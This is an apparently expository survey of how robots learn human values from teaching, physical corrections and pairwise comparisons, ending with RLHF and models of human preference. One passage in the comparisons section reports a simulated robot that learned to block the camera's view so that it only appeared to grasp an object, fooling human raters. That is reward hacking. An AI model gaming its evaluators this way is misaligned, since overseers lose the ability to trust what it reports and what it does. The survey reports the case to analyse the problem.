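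That certainty drops quickly as the person's β falls. The same calculation gives a belief of 0.71 for a person with β = 5 and 0.31 for one with β = 1, which is still too low to change what the robot builds. If the imagined robot never made mistakes, both first moves would be equally good for the tall shape, and the signal would disappear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that as the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the person's β must grow exponentially to keep the signal clear.

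The proof that one round is enough covers *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions. Each goal must have best teaching actions that no other goal shares, and using those actions must not lower the reward compared with a game in which the robot knew the goal from the start. The office-supplies example fails the second condition, because making one of each lowers the person's reward by 0.02. For games that meet both conditions, the computing time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The simulations, which had no human participants, plot the robot's belief for different values of b and β. The literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1.

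The same reward rules show what happens when people don't teach. With b = 0.2 and otherwise perfect play, the average rewards are:

| | Person who teaches | Person who only builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot loses points when an ordinary builder who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. It scores higher on average only if more than half of people teach. For b below one-third, the general threshold is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which rises to 78% at b = 0.1 and 89% at b = 0.05. Milli and Dragan's objection therefore holds in this task too, and becomes stronger as the low shape becomes less likely.

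But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mainly defend the person's control. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong. In this task, the pragmatic robot lets the person get either shape by choosing the right first block, which the literal robot doesn't. This is an advantage, but the task doesn't show that it requires pragmatic reasoning. The pragmatic robot adds a side block whatever the person does. A much simpler robot that always added the block both shapes need, and left the other to the person, would give them the same control.

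### Showing people what the robot has learned

Teaching is easier when the teacher can see what the learner has understood. In most of the models above, people already know what the robot believes. Li, Shi and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). Their simulated person keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief and favours those that best explain its actions. This improved the robot's learning in two simulated tasks. Making the person more rational helped only up to a point. When the rationality parameter β was 10, the person worked out the robot's belief sooner than when it was 5, but the robot ended up less sure of the person's preference. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people give fewer informative signals.

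A robot can also show its teacher directly what it believes. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a person teaches a robot to sort objects into bins. When the person picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go, and moves more slowly if it is less confident. In simulations, this helped teachers choose better examples when the robot started with a wrong belief. If the robot lacked a necessary feature, no example could teach it the task, but the teacher could see that it wasn't learning.

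Huang and colleagues then tested the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner, and in person with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. They found that feedback could improve both the learner's accuracy and people's estimates of what it knew. With the PR2, the effects were stronger when people had been told what its gaze meant. Some people who hadn't been told thought the robot was only acknowledging them.

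In *two-way value alignment*, the robot learns what the person values while the person learns what the robot thinks they value. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a computer game in which a human commander guides three robot scouts across a dangerous map. The experimenters gave each commander a set of weights for saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts, who didn't know the weights, proposed moves, and the commander accepted or rejected each one. The scouts' learning algorithm was partly pragmatic, since it also accounted for why the commander had given that combination of answers instead of another.

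The 135 participants formed three equal groups. One saw only the proposals, another also saw a one-sentence reason for each, and the third saw a fuller explanation that covered the costs, the benefits and the scouts' current estimates. Yuan and colleagues scored how closely the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The final scores were about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief reasons and 0.5 with full explanations.

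The scouts' learning did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations, possibly because commanders had only eight combinations of answers to choose from in each round, so extra understanding might not have changed their choice. Full explanations did help people estimate the scouts' values more accurately. People who saw only proposals didn't get better at this during the game. Trust in the scouts was similar in all three groups.

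This is good evidence that explanations help people teach, but it doesn't test pragmatic inference, because all three groups used the same learning algorithm. The weights were also known numbers on a screen, which made them easier to express than most of what people care about.

### Scaling up assistance games

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

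PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing in this game. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so building less was the easiest way to avoid losing points. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, works out the plan separately from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The algorithm then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

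An assistant trained with a simulated person is only useful if real people behave like the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human behavior with recordings of five people playing 18 house-building games. The model closest to noisy rationality was the worst at predicting people's actions. It also built too fast, finishing 79% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26% in three minutes.

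They then tested the assistant with real people, who each built the same house once for practice and then four times under different conditions in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

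The assistant did this without explicitly assuming that people teach. Its model of human behavior combines pursuing the goal with imitating recorded players, so it includes teaching only to the extent that those players taught their human helper. The results therefore support assistance games more than they support pragmatic reasoning. The task is also simpler than learning unstated values in one important way, because every participant had an exact plan of what they wanted.

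*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient method guaranteed to let a person and an assistant learn to work together well. In each round of the paper's repeated game, the person has a preference θ, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, responds, and then sees the reward they both receive. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's task easier than in the original assistance game.

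The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies the two players could have chosen if they had known all the preferences in advance. The algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark's reward, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

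The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a demanding algorithm. In each round, the person must use all the earlier preferences to calculate what an ideal planner would have both players do, and then carry out their own part.

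## Learning from physical corrections, 2013–2026

Correcting a robot arm is easier than teaching it by demonstration, because the person doesn't have to plan what to show it. Someone standing beside the arm can wait until it does something wrong and then push it. In the first research on corrections, people only had to make the robot's plan a little better.

In *coactive learning*, the robot proposes a trajectory and the person offers a better one, which may still be far from ideal. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) supplied the basic algorithm, and *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied it to Baxter, a two-armed robot, at a mock grocery checkout. Demonstrating a movement is hard with arms like Baxter's, because the person has to get the whole arm's posture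 right at every moment. Instead, people could watch the robot's candidate movements on a screen and click on the first one that was better than the top-ranked one, or they could hold the robot's wrist, which made the arm weightless, and move one point of the path by hand. The robot then added the features of the better path to its weights and subtracted the features of its own.

The guarantee depends on how much each correction helps. In the coffee example, a careful owner scores the short path at −4, a middle path at −3 and the long path at −2, so moving the arm from the short path to the middle one closes half the gap to the best path. If corrections close at least a fraction κ of the gap on average, then after T tasks the robot's average loss per task is at most

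$$\frac{2C\,\|\theta^*\|}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}$$

Here θ* denotes the person's true weights and C is the largest possible length of the feature vector. Someone who closes a tenth of the gap with each correction may therefore need 25 times as many corrections as someone who closes half. The robot doesn't need the value of κ, but if people's corrections systematically fall short of κ, the bound gains a term that may never shrink.

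To test this, an expert rated 1,300 trajectories for 16 checkout tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the coactive robot's top choice averaged 89% of the best available rating. Hand-written rules averaged 57%, and a method that treated every correction as a perfect demonstration averaged 45%. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, found that the coactive robot also beat both alternatives on 35 household tasks, though there the hand-written rules came last. The robot did better when it treated a correction as an improvement on its plan rather than as exactly what the person wanted.

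Five people also trained Baxter themselves on ten tasks. They needed about three clicks, two hand corrections and five and a half minutes per task. On average, they rated the movements they had taught 3.8 and those the others had taught 3.6, so the study offers little evidence that the robot learned individual preferences.

### From disturbance to evidence

In coactive learning, people usually reviewed a plan before the robot carried it out. People who share a room with a robot also push it while it is moving, and most robots treat this as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, the standard method, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path, giving way when someone pushes and returning when they let go. To keep a cup away from a laptop, the owner must hold the arm off course until it has passed the laptop, and again on the next trip.

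Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a person's push is evidence about how the robot should do its task. People seldom push a robot that is doing what they want, so a push suggests that both the robot's plan and the objective weights that produced it are wrong.

Losey and colleagues set out the full method in 2021. It treats each push as an observation of the person's hidden weights θ. The model assumes that people choose pushes in a noisily rational way, weighing the improvement against a penalty for their own effort. Impedance control is the special case in which every push is equally likely whatever θ is, so no push can change the robot's belief about θ.

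Solving this problem exactly takes far too long for an arm that must respond within a second or so. Losey and colleagues therefore simplify it in three ways:

- The robot plans as if it were about to learn θ anyway, so it never does anything just to find out more.
- It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full belief.
- It compares whole trajectories instead of individual actions.

Comparing trajectories requires an extra step, because a push lasts only a moment. The robot has to guess the whole path that the person had in mind, and it does so by bending its own:

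$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

ξ_r is the robot's planned path, and ξ_h is the path it infers the person wants. U_h contains the force of the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, while μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so pushing one point also moves those near it. Suppose a path has three points between a fixed start and a fixed end. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues use, a push that moves the middle point by 10 centimetres moves the points on either side by 5. Without the links, only the middle point would move, leaving a sharp kink in the path.

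The robot could simply follow the bent path, but then it would have learned nothing about the next obstacle. Instead, it looks for weights that make the bent path score as far above the original as possible without straying too far from its earlier estimate. This leads to a short update rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

If the correction increases a feature, that feature's weight goes up. The step size α sets how strongly the robot reacts. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task. Apart from the step size, this is the coactive learning rule, with the path the person bent serving as the improved path. Losey and colleagues added a derivation of the rule from a model of why people push, and made it work in the middle of a movement.

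### Learning things the person didn't mean

Suppose the robot tracks how close the cup passes to the laptop and how much the cup tilts. It starts with weights of 0 and −0.5, so it ignores the laptop but tries to keep the cup level. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally tips the cup a little. Closeness falls by 0.6 and tilt rises by 0.2. With α = 0.5, the update is

$$0.5 \times (-0.6,\ +0.2) = (-0.3,\ +0.1)$$

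The new weights are −0.3 and −0.4. The robot has correctly learned to avoid the laptop, but it now also puts less weight on not spilling the coffee. Five pushes like this would remove the penalty for tilting. This is *unintended learning*, and the owner has to notice it and undo it with more pushes.

In 2018, the same group proposed updating one feature at a time. The robot assumes that each push is about a single feature and changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the example, the weights become −0.3 and −0.5, as the owner intended. The owner can still correct the tilt a moment later with another push.

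The rule works only if the accidental change is smaller than the intended one. If the push had reduced closeness by 0.2 and increased tilt by 0.6, the robot would have learned only from the accidental tilt. The features also need comparable scales, because otherwise which one "changed most" would depend on the units.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. Their simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. The two rules worked equally well with a simulated person who never made mistakes.

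### The two JACO2 studies

Losey and colleagues then ran two studies with people and a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. In one, ten people each did three tasks twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used ordinary impedance control. The robot carried a cup and made a different mistake in each task: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or passed it over a laptop.

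The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person, and it stayed closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also rated the robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

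Learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

The other study compared the two update rules with twelve people. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other its tilt was wrong too. Updating one feature at a time sent the weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks. It also produced more accurate final weights when both features were wrong. But when participants only had to correct the height, the robot ended up with a more accurate tilt and a significantly less accurate height.

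Participants felt that the one-at-a-time robot understood their corrections better and left them less to undo. However, the researchers had told them which rule the robot was using, which could have influenced these ratings. The choice of rule did not significantly affect how long or how hard people pushed, or how successful they felt.

These studies show that people can use pushes to give a robot a goal, but not that the robot can discover what they privately want. The researchers chose every goal and showed participants the desired path beforehand, because they had no other way to measure success. The robot considered only two or three features, which were easy to understand and always included the ones that mattered. Later work deals with corrections that none of the robot's features explain. The robot also always started with a mistake, which gave participants a good reason to push it,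 so the studies provide little evidence about how often a household robot would learn from an accidental bump. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds, and none was older than 34.

### Corrections that make sense only together

The update rule treats each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person wants to redirect them without squeezing or stretching the bag, but can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm distorts the bag until the person moves the second. A robot that interprets the first push alone infers that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

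Li and colleagues instead score the whole series of K corrections under each possible θ:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta^{K-k} R(\xi_k; \theta) - \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|a_k\|^2$$

The path after the k-th correction is ξ_k, and a_k is the push itself. The factor δ gives earlier paths less weight, and γ is the cost of effort. Before the task, the robot also calculates D*(θ), the best score that any series of K corrections could earn under each θ. The probability of the person's corrections is then roughly

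$$P(\text{corrections} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

A goal becomes more credible if the person's corrections score close to the best anyone could have achieved for that goal. If the corrections fall 0.2 short of the best score for one goal and 2 short for another, the robot's belief in the first rises from 0.5 to 0.86. A brief squeeze of the bag therefore doesn't count against the goal of protecting it, because nobody pushing one arm at a time could have avoided the squeeze.

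Nine people tried this with real robot arms, five times each. The robot had to identify which of three possible sets of weights the experimenters had assigned. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the series of pushes together, and 31% when it considered each push separately, about the same as guessing. Using only the final path, it was right 53% of the time, but it could do this only after the corrections were over. In a simpler online task with a single simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole series. The extra calculation is therefore most useful when people can't fix everything at once. It would be harder with realistic goals, because the robot needs a best score for every θ it considers.

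### People correct good and bad robots differently

All these methods assume that people judge a movement in the same way regardless of who makes it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people, who each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes and corrected it whenever they saw fit. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the rest. The robot also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, direct path, legible motion exaggerated its direction to reveal the goal early, and illegible motion headed towards the wrong place at first.

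Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and give it more leeway. They found the opposite:

| | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

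They think people expect more from a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness from correcting the bad robot so often seems a less likely explanation, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

The results for missed and unnecessary corrections are more reliable than those for timing. The timing analysis treated almost 2,000 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. Wang and colleagues also deceived the participants into thinking that the robot was learning from them. It followed a fixed script, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that improved.

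Still, the findings are a problem for a robot with a fixed model of how people weigh improvement against effort. As the robot gets better, its owner may start correcting smaller faults, and the robot could wrongly infer that the owner's preferences have changed. The same study found some support for the assumption that people trade precision against effort. Corrections that took more effort were more precise, but the correlation was weak, so effort is not a reliable sign of precision. For the less competent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion.

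### What happened before the push

The update rule compares the person's path with the one the robot would have taken next. It doesn't use what the robot did before the person intervened, although that behaviour presumably prompted the correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) used the timing of corrections to improve a robot's estimates of the goal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned the robot's behaviour before and after a correction into comparisons.

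For the behaviour after the correction, one study matched 30 points on the person's path with 30 on the robot's abandoned plan and assumed that the person preferred their own path at each point. For the behaviour before the correction, the study tried two theories. In the first, the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment was better than the next. In the second, it improved up to some point and then deteriorated. A neural network then learned to give the preferred moment in each pair a higher value.

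Their data were 876 corrections from 120 people supervising an arm that picked up and placed objects. They tested whether the learned values could identify where the object should go and predict how soon the person would intervene. Lower numbers are better in both columns of these preliminary results:

| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
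|---|---|---|
| After: matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

Goal error measures how far the robot's probabilities for different goals were from the correct ones. The way people corrected the robot was most useful for finding the goal, while the timing of their corrections was most useful for predicting the next one. A model that combined matched points with steady decline did well on both tests, but it was not significantly better than the best single source on either. It worked about as well for people whose corrections had not been used to fit it.

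A weighted sum of the same features, the form of reward that most earlier work on corrections uses, did much worse than the neural network. Its error in inferring the goal was at least 1.57, whichever comparisons it learned from. This may be partly due to the features, which described things like the direction and consistency of the movement. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so they can't say whether their method would reduce the number of corrections people have to make. The goals were also places on a table, which are much simpler than a preference about how to handle a cup.

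### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even with better interpretation, a robot can't always tell from a push what the person wanted to correct. When the owner drags the arm away from the laptop, the path also gets longer and the arm changes posture. If a mug stands beside the laptop, the arm moves away from that too, and the push doesn't show which object mattered.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person rearrange the scene until the movement is acceptable. They built the system in extended reality, where people can move virtual objects around a virtual robot without breaking anything. If the owner moves the laptop out of the way, the arm's posture and the length of its path stay the same. In the earlier example, the feature change would be (−0.6, 0) instead of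 (−0.6, +0.2), so the robot would have no accidental tilt to learn from.

Ngui and colleagues tested this by training neural networks to learn a new feature, "avoid the laptop", from examples in which either the robot's arm or the laptop moved. In a scene with a cup next to the laptop, no network could learn from the arm's movements which object to avoid. When the laptop moved instead, a network that represented each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the right feature. Two networks with a more flexible description of the scene marked too wide an area as dangerous, and an earlier method that used only the objects' positions failed.

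In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The more flexible networks did best, but they learned this from arm movements, so the result isn't evidence that editing the scene works. Editing also doesn't help with preferences about the movement itself, such as its speed, so people would still need to correct the robot for those.

The researchers produced all the examples themselves, and they plan a user study to find out when people naturally choose to move an object instead of the arm. Outside extended reality, the robot would also have to recognise that an edit was a correction. An owner who moves a laptop may be protecting it from the coffee, or may just want to use it elsewhere.

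## Learning from comparisons, 2012–2026

When an owner pushes a robot's arm or moves a laptop out of its way, the robot has to guess what the owner was trying to change. Showing the owner two movements and asking which is better removes much of the guesswork, because the owner means the answer as feedback and the options are known.

People can compare movements that they couldn't perform themselves, just as they can praise them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) add in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people find it hard to give a movement a numerical score. Comparing two movements doesn't require this.

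*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes two earlier studies of learning from comparisons, both from 2012. Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems with hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues proposed asking about short clips, but tested this only with simulated answers.

The usual model of the answer is the noisily rational model with two options, A and B:

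$$P(A \succ B \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ, as it does after a demonstration.

A choice between two options gives the robot at most one bit of information, but the robot may have to learn several weights that could each take any value. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes good demonstrations as hard to get and comparisons as easy to get but very inefficient, so it combines the two.

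### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also make better use of comparisons by choosing its questions carefully. Sadigh and colleagues' system keeps a distribution over the possible weights and generates the pair of movements whose answer should eliminate as much of that distribution as possible. In a driving simulation, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose or generate their own questions. For two movements, this criterion, called *volume removal*, amounts to maximising

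$$V = 1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

where P(A) and P(B) are the robot's predictions of how likely the owner is to choose each movement. V reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot considers both answers equally likely.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in volume removal. A robot may be unable to predict an answer either because it doesn't know what its owner wants or because the two movements are identical. The researchers proved that a choice between identical movements gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method has worked in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another question that scores slightly lower but is more useful. Even that question may be too hard to answer. For example, a robot that knows only that its owner's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask whether 4.9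 or 5.1 is better. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the owner couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

Their alternative is to maximise the *information gain*, which subtracts the owner's own uncertainty from the robot's:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - E_\theta\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\big]$$

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. In the coffee example with β = 1, a careful owner picks the long path over the short one with probability 0.881, and an indifferent owner does so with probability 0.269. If the robot thinks the two kinds of owner are equally likely, it expects the answer "long" with probability 0.575, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.984 bits. The answer's entropy is 0.527 bits for a careful owner and 0.840 for an indifferent one, or 0.684 on average. Asking therefore gives the robot an expected 0.984 − 0.684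 = 0.30 bits of information, out of the 1 bit it needs to be certain which kind of owner it has.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short path or long path? | 0.489 | 0.30 bits |
| Short path or an identical short path? | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Volume removal favours the useless question. The useful one would provide 0.97 bits of information if the owner's answers were reliable (β = 5), but only 0.004 bits if they were much less reliable (β = 0.1).

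The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop once no question's gain outweighs its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 bits per question. If the owner first answers "long", repeating the question would gain 0.23 bits, so the robot should ask again. If the owner first answers "short", repeating it would gain only 0.14 bits, so the robot should stop.

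In the user studies, 15 people trained a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 trained a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from them. The experimenters had asked participants to rank the features beforehand so that their answers would be consistent, which probably made these participants more reliable than most people.

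Later work changed several parts of this method. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible statistical model of the reward. Finding each question takes a long computation, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes generating several at once. A more basic objection is that learning the weights precisely may be the wrong aim. In the coffee example, the best path is the same whether the laptop penalty is 3 or 300, so a question that separates those two values wouldn't change what the robot does at this table. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) therefore proposes choosing questions by measuring how much two reward functions differ in effect, and other researchers ask about features whose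 importance is still unclear.

### A reward function without hand-written features

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the list of features with a neural network. The network looks at what the robot observes and does at each step, and outputs a reward r̂. A separate network, the policy, practises in simulation to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can. Meanwhile, people compare pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the reward network learns from their answers. It does so by minimising

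$$-\sum \log \hat{P}(\text{preferred clip} \succ \text{other clip})$$

where P̂ is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and the reward of a clip is the sum of r̂ over its steps. Each answer thus raises the predicted reward of the preferred clip relative to the other one.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) modified the noisily rational model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the unmodified model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between two clips grows, but people press the wrong button on easy questions too. The modified model allows at least a 5% chance of a wrong answer, so a single slip distorts the reward less.

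"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested learning from people's comparisons of short video clips on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. After 700 human answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as ones that had learned from the true reward function. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated answers to equally efficient. The exception was the four-legged robot, which learned better from human answers, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which it was standing upright. These results are rough, since each task had only one run with human feedback, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks.

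Comparisons also worked for behaviour that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

Careful choice of questions mattered less here than in the earlier studies. The system trained several reward networks and asked about the clips on which they disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than asking at random. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to disagreement being a crude measure of how useful an answer would be. Having people answer questions throughout training mattered more. When all the questions came at the start, the reward network learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, for example,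 some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played endless rallies.

Continued feedback doesn't help if people can't see what is wrong. One simulated robot being trained to grasp an object learned instead to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, and the reward network learned from their answers as intended. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The underlying problem is harder to fix, because a comparison records which behaviour looked better to the person. With enough practice, a policy may learn to look successful without doing the task, if that is easier.

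Researchers soon applied the same procedure to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips of robots. This procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots.

### What a choice expresses

Christiano and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the total reward earned during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car scraping the wall and escaping. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no collision, but most people would prefer the second.

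They propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_{t \in \sigma} r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

Here V* is the best total reward available from a given point on, and r_t is the reward at step t of the clip. Regret resembles the advantage function that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain praise, but it compares the robot's behaviour with perfect behaviour instead of with the robot's usual behaviour.

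Suppose the careful coffee owner sees two clips, each showing the cup's first half-unit of travel. One follows the long path, and the other follows the short path and stops before the laptop. The best the owner can hope for from the start is −2. After the second clip, the best continuation is to turn back and take the long path.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best reward still available | Regret |
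|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the long path | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Start of the short path | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

The total-reward model predicts that the owner will choose at random, while the regret model with β = 1 predicts that the owner will prefer the long path's clip 73% of the time. If the owner keeps preferring that clip, a robot that assumes total reward has to conclude that the first half of the short path is bad in itself, even on a table with no laptop. The two models make the same predictions when both clips run from the same start to the end of the task, so the 0.30 bits calculated for the two complete paths applies to both models.

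Knox and colleagues also proved that answers based on total reward can lack information the robot needs, however many answers it gets. Suppose one reward function takes away 1 point for each step until the robot reaches a goal, and another gives 1 point for each step. If the clips are equally long, both functions give the same difference in total reward between any two clips, so the predicted answers are the same. But a robot that earns a point per step should never reach the goal. With unlimited answers that follow the regret model, a robot can always find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

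To find out which model describes people better, they collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 online participants, who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van lost money for each move and for hitting roadblocks, and its trip could end when it reached the destination or hit a sheep. The regret model predicted people's answers better, but neither model did very well. On average (a geometric mean), the regret model gave the answer people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. With small amounts of data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model, but with large amounts both led to near-optimal driving.

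This is decent evidence that people consider more than what happens in the clip, but weaker evidence for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The participants had learned the rules of the game and practised it first, whereas someone judging an unfamiliar robot may have little idea what the best behaviour is. The regret model also doesn't account for other systematic errors in people's answers, such as cognitive biases.

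### Changing the answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to answer the way a model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people. They used the same kind of delivery game and tried to change only how people turned what they valued into a choice, not what they valued. One group saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen. This is impossible in real use because it requires already knowing the reward function, but it tests whether people can be influenced at all. Other participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities. In a third experiment, the researchers changed only the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on total reward, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage answers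 based on regret.

| What the researchers did | Answers moved towards total reward? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity on screen | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in a different game | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

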